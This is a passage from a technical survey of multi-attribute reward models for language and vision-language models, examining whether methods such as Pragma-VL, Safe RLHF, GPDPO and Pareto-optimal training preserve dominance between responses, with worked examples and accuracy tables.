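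*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses context-dependent weights for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated answers from six models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from −2 to 2, and chose one of five pairs of weights, from (1, 0) for a harmless question to (0, 1) for an explicitly dangerous one. It repeated both steps five times. *Pragma-VL* then shifts the weights by a randomly drawn amount, according to how far the five ratings of each answer agreed, so two answers to the same question can have different weights.

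Shifting the weights separately for each answer can put a dominance violation into the training labels. Suppose the initial weights are 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. Answers A and C both score 0 on helpfulness, but A scores 2 on harmlessness and C scores 1. If the shift gives A the weights (0.9, 0.1) and C the weights (0.6, 0.4), A's label is 0.2 and C's is 0.4, so the less harmless answer gets the higher label. Averaging the shifted weights over all the answers to a question would prevent this.

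In *Pragma-VL*, the total comes from a third head trained together with the heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is again not a computed sum. The design is not monotone by construction, because the total need not rise when the other two scores do. Wen and colleagues compared this design with two alternatives on validation pairs whose labels differed by at least two points.

| Design | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Accuracy of the total |
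|---|---|---|---|
| One head for the total | – | – | 79.1% |
| Attribute heads first, then a small network that combines them | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| All three heads trained together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Learning the attributes clearly helped the model predict the total. None of the three designs is monotone by construction, since the small network in the second has no restriction on its weights. Wen and colleagues did not test a sum of the two attribute scores with non-negative weights for each prompt, so the table does not show how much accuracy a monotone design would lose.

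They then used the total to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, its answers beat the original model's in 58.5% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 65.1% on harmlessness. With an extra training stage on recognising risks in images, the figures rose to 62.7% and 67.9%. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons, so any bias in its ratings would raise the results.

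### Joint training on comparisons and attribute ratings

Ratings of separate attributes are much scarcer than plain comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues train one network on both. One head learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the others learn to predict attribute ratings with a squared-error loss. The developer can score a response with the comparison head alone, the mean of the attribute heads, or the average of the two.

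Only the mean of the attribute heads is monotone in the attribute scores. The comparison head is an ordinary single-score reward model, and when its score is added to the mean, a response that leads on every attribute can still get a lower total. Under the assumptions of a theorem in the paper, the attribute mean is at least c × (comparison score) − ε, for constants c and ε. This lower bound doesn't determine which of two responses has the higher attribute mean. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, comparison scores of 2 for A and 3 for C guarantee attribute means of at least 0 and 0.5. The actual means could be 4 and 1, with A ahead on every attribute but behind on the comparison head.

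The main experiment on Gemma 2B gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the monotone score loses. It used either 400,000 comparisons with ratings by GPT models or 40,000 comparisons with human ratings from HelpSteer2. The figures are average accuracies on RewardBench.

| Training and score | 400,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Attribute ratings only | 50.6% | 55.8% |
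| Joint, comparison head | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Joint, mean of attribute heads | 63.6% | 65.4% |

Joint training improved both kinds of score, but the monotone score was still 9.2 and 5.6 points less accurate than the comparison head. With the larger data set, it was also less accurate than a plain Bradley–Terry model.

Part of that gap probably comes from the equal weights. With Mistral 7B as the base model and the smaller data set, the mean of the attribute heads reached 79.9% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained another network to set the weights, accuracy rose to 89.0%. If that network takes only the prompt as input and never outputs a negative weight, the combined score still respects dominance among responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on 20,000 attribute ratings reached 90.4%, the same as ArmoRM, an earlier multi-attribute model trained on 585,000.

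A monotone combination can also score one attribute in the wrong direction. HelpSteer2 rates verbosity, and a plain mean rewards it like correctness, so a response that gains two points of verbosity and loses one of correctness scores higher. The total is monotone in the scores, but it penalises saving tokens. The developer has to reverse or drop the verbosity score before the guarantee applies to cost.

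### A limit on harm

Safe RLHF avoids fixing a weight on safety in advance. Dai and colleagues maximise the average helpfulness reward subject to a limit on the average harm score. Training does this with the reward

helpfulness − λ × harm,

and raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, while the policy is within it. At any moment this is a weighted sum in which more harm never helps, so it cannot score a response above one that is both more helpful and less harmful. Changing λ during training can reorder trade-offs but not dominated pairs. As with any sum, this holds only for the learned scores.

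A developer could instead apply the limit to each response, discarding those above it and keeping the most helpful of the rest. This also respects dominance, because if C passes the limit, a less harmful A passes too, and A is at least as helpful. But the rule ignores differences in harm below the limit, so two equally helpful responses tie even if one is much safer.

A limit on average harm allows rare disasters. A policy whose harm score is 0 on 99% of its responses and 90 on the other 1% averages 0.9, which satisfies a limit of 1. The stochastic-dominance condition in the 2026 work by Chittepu and colleagues would reject this policy if the reference policy always scored 1, because this policy is more likely than the reference to exceed a harm score of 50. Both conditions are compatible with dominance between responses, since replacing a response with a safer and more helpful one never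 makes either condition harder to satisfy. The r − λc ranking by Chittepu and colleagues respects dominance for the same reason as the Safe RLHF reward.

Wen and colleagues reproduced Safe RLHF-V, the version for images, with their own reward models and reported results for the best of four limits. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 57.7% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 46.9% on helpfulness. Wen and colleagues' own reward, without the extra visual training, achieved 65.1% and 58.5%. The reproduction was done by researchers with a competing method and covers one benchmark. It also measures average quality, and average helpfulness can fall even if the reward orders every dominated pair correctly.

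A developer could also limit the expense of following the advice. The reward would become helpfulness − λ × harm − μ × expense, with μ also non-negative, and the same argument would apply to all three attributes.

### Training a policy on dominated pairs

*GPDPO* trains a policy directly on pairs in which one response dominates the other, alongside an ordinary reward-based objective. It has no combined reward model to check. The task is calling software tools, and simple rules compute the rewards. One reward, from −3 to 3, measures whether the call matches the correct one, and another, from 0 to 1, measures length.

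The method builds on GD²PO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each with the group's average on every reward. GD²PO discards a response that is above average on one reward and below average on another, because the two rewards push the policy in opposite directions. This constructed group of four responses shows what discarding such responses can waste.

| Response | Correctness | Length reward |
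|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.8 |

The averages are 0 and 0.6, so all four responses conflict and GD²PO discards them all. Yet response 1 dominates response 2, and response 3 dominates response 4. *GPDPO* recovers such pairs in three steps:

1. Find every pair in the group in which one response dominates the other and GD²PO has discarded at least one of the two.
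2. For each response, calculate u, the average over its tokens of the log of the new policy's probability divided by that of the policy that generated it.
3. Add a loss of −log σ(0.1 × (u_w − u_l)) for each pair, where w is the dominating response and l the dominated one. This loss adjusts only the discarded responses and treats the others as fixed reference points.

Such pairs are common. With two rewards, 88% of the discarded responses dominated another response in their group or were dominated by one, and 23% matched the correct tool call exactly.

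The main test used API-Bank, a set of 597 questions about calling tools. Six variants trained on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, gave these results.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GD²PO | 62.48% |
| Pairs ordered by the scalar total | 61.81% |
| Initial policy kept as the reference throughout | 62.81% |
| Strict dominance only | 63.48% |
| Dominance used to adjust the rewards | 63.82% |
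| Full method, ordinary dominance | 64.99% |

The full method scores 3.18 points higher in accuracy than ordering by the scalar total. The total here is a sum with equal positive weights, so it orders every dominated pair correctly. It also imposes an order on the trade-offs, and the lower accuracy suggests that training on those did more harm than good.

The differences between variants are small for the size of the test. That lead amounts to nineteen questions out of 597, and the 1.51-point gap between strict and ordinary dominance amounts to nine. The standard error of each accuracy is about two points, and each figure comes from a single training run. When only the weight on the pairwise loss changed, the full method's accuracy ranged from 63.15% to 64.99%, a spread larger than the gap between strict and ordinary dominance. With Qwen3-4B and two rewards, the full method reached 66.00%,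 half a point above the best competing method.

The experiment also has the cost attribute backwards, because its length reward rises with the number of words of reasoning, up to 512. If two calls are equally correct, the one that took more words dominates, so a developer who wanted to save tokens would have to reverse the reward. The rewards come from rules that check a known answer, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with learned scores for safety or helpfulness.

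### When estimated attribute rewards keep a policy Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on average on every attribute and better on at least one. If a Pareto-optimal policy can choose its answer to each prompt freely, it never gives a dominated answer, because switching to the dominating answer would raise one average without lowering any other. Drago and colleagues ask when a policy trained on estimated attribute rewards is Pareto optimal for the true rewards.

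They estimate the rewards from comparisons alone, without a rating of any attribute. The expert can prefer either option, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. Let δ be the list of the first option's leads on d attributes. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- prefer the first: half the sum of the leads
- prefer the second: minus half that sum
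- equivalent: a constant α
- incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of the leads) + β

For two attributes with γ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0, if the first option leads by 2 on one attribute and by 1 on the other, the expert prefers it with probability 62% and calls the pair incomparable with probability 20%. If it instead trails by 1 on the second attribute, these probabilities are 26% and 46%.

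These answers depend only on the sum and the spread of the leads, so they cannot fully identify the attributes. With two attributes, we cannot tell which is which or determine the scale of the conflict between them. With three, there are infinitely many solutions. For example, true leads of 6, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum and spread as leads of −1.33, 4.17 and 4.17. One transformation that turns the first set into the second can be applied to every pair in the data without changing the probability of any answer. The estimated rewards may therefore show a trade-off where one option actually dominates.

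Even so, some policies trained on the estimates are not dominated by any other policy. The sum of the attributes is always identified, so a policy that is optimal for equal weights on the estimated rewards is also optimal for equal weights on the true ones. With other weights, because of the ambiguity, training on the estimates is equivalent to training on the true rewards with a different set of weights. If the chosen weights are close enough to equal, the equivalent weights on the true rewards are all positive. The policy then maximises a positive-weighted sum of the true attributes, so the two-line proof, applied to averages, rules out dominance.

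The chosen weights are close enough if their distance from equal weights is less than 1/√(d(d − 1)), where d is the number of attributes. With two attributes, every pair of positive weights qualifies. With three, the limit is 0.41, which gives the following guarantees.

| Weights on the three estimated attributes | Distance from equal | Guarantee for the true attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | Pareto optimal |
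| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.33 | Pareto optimal |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.57 | no policy is better on all three by more than 12% of the largest range |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.82 | the same, with 25% |

The largest range is the biggest possible difference between any two policies on a single attribute. A developer who puts 80% of the weight on safety therefore loses the full guarantee, even though all the weights are positive.

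The guarantee requires that the attributes be linear in known features, that the comparisons be varied enough, and that the fitted model reproduce the expert's answer probabilities exactly, which is only approximately possible with finite data. The fit can also stop at a suboptimal local optimum. Drago and colleagues call the identifiability results vacuous for more than three attributes, and they illustrate the theory on a small grid world, not on a language model. The guarantee holds in only one direction, since training on the estimates may miss many Pareto-optimal policies.

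The ambiguity arises because labellers are asked only for overall comparisons. If they rate safety, cost and helpfulness separately, each reward corresponds to a named attribute, and any transformation that mixes the rewards can be detected.

### The price of separate scores

Those ratings are expensive. The 70,000 pairs in ENCORE contain 140,000 responses, so scoring each response on ten rules takes 1.4 million ratings. An ordinary reward model would need only 70,000 choices between responses. Scoring three attributes instead of ten would still take 420,000 ratings. Developers usually have a language model produce that many ratings, and its bias toward a confident tone then affects every attribute score.

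The developer also must choose the attributes before collecting ratings, because adding one later means rating the old responses again. A longer list is not always safer, because the guarantee applies to fewer pairs. If attributes are independent, one response is better on all three in a quarter of pairs, but better on all ten in only one pair in 512. Related attributes agree more often, but the guarantee still covers fewer pairs as the list grows.

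A reward model limited to a short list of attributes is less accurate when people value something that isn't on the list. Suppose 60% of people choose the gel because it takes no physical effort, and they know about its hazard and price. A monotone model of safety, cost and helpfulness must predict that most people choose the plunger, however much data it is trained on. An ordinary reward model could learn that most people prefer the gel.

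A compromise is to add a learned correction, limited to between −b and b, to the monotone total. The correction can then rank a dominated response higher only if the other response's weighted lead is less than 2b. If b is 0.5, that threshold is 1. With a weight of 0.2 on each attribute, the plunger's lead over the gel is 1.6, so the correction can't reverse it. A response that leads by one point on each attribute has a lead of 0.6 and could still lose. Raising b lets the model learn more about qualities missing from the list of attributes, but guarantees dominance on fewer pairs.
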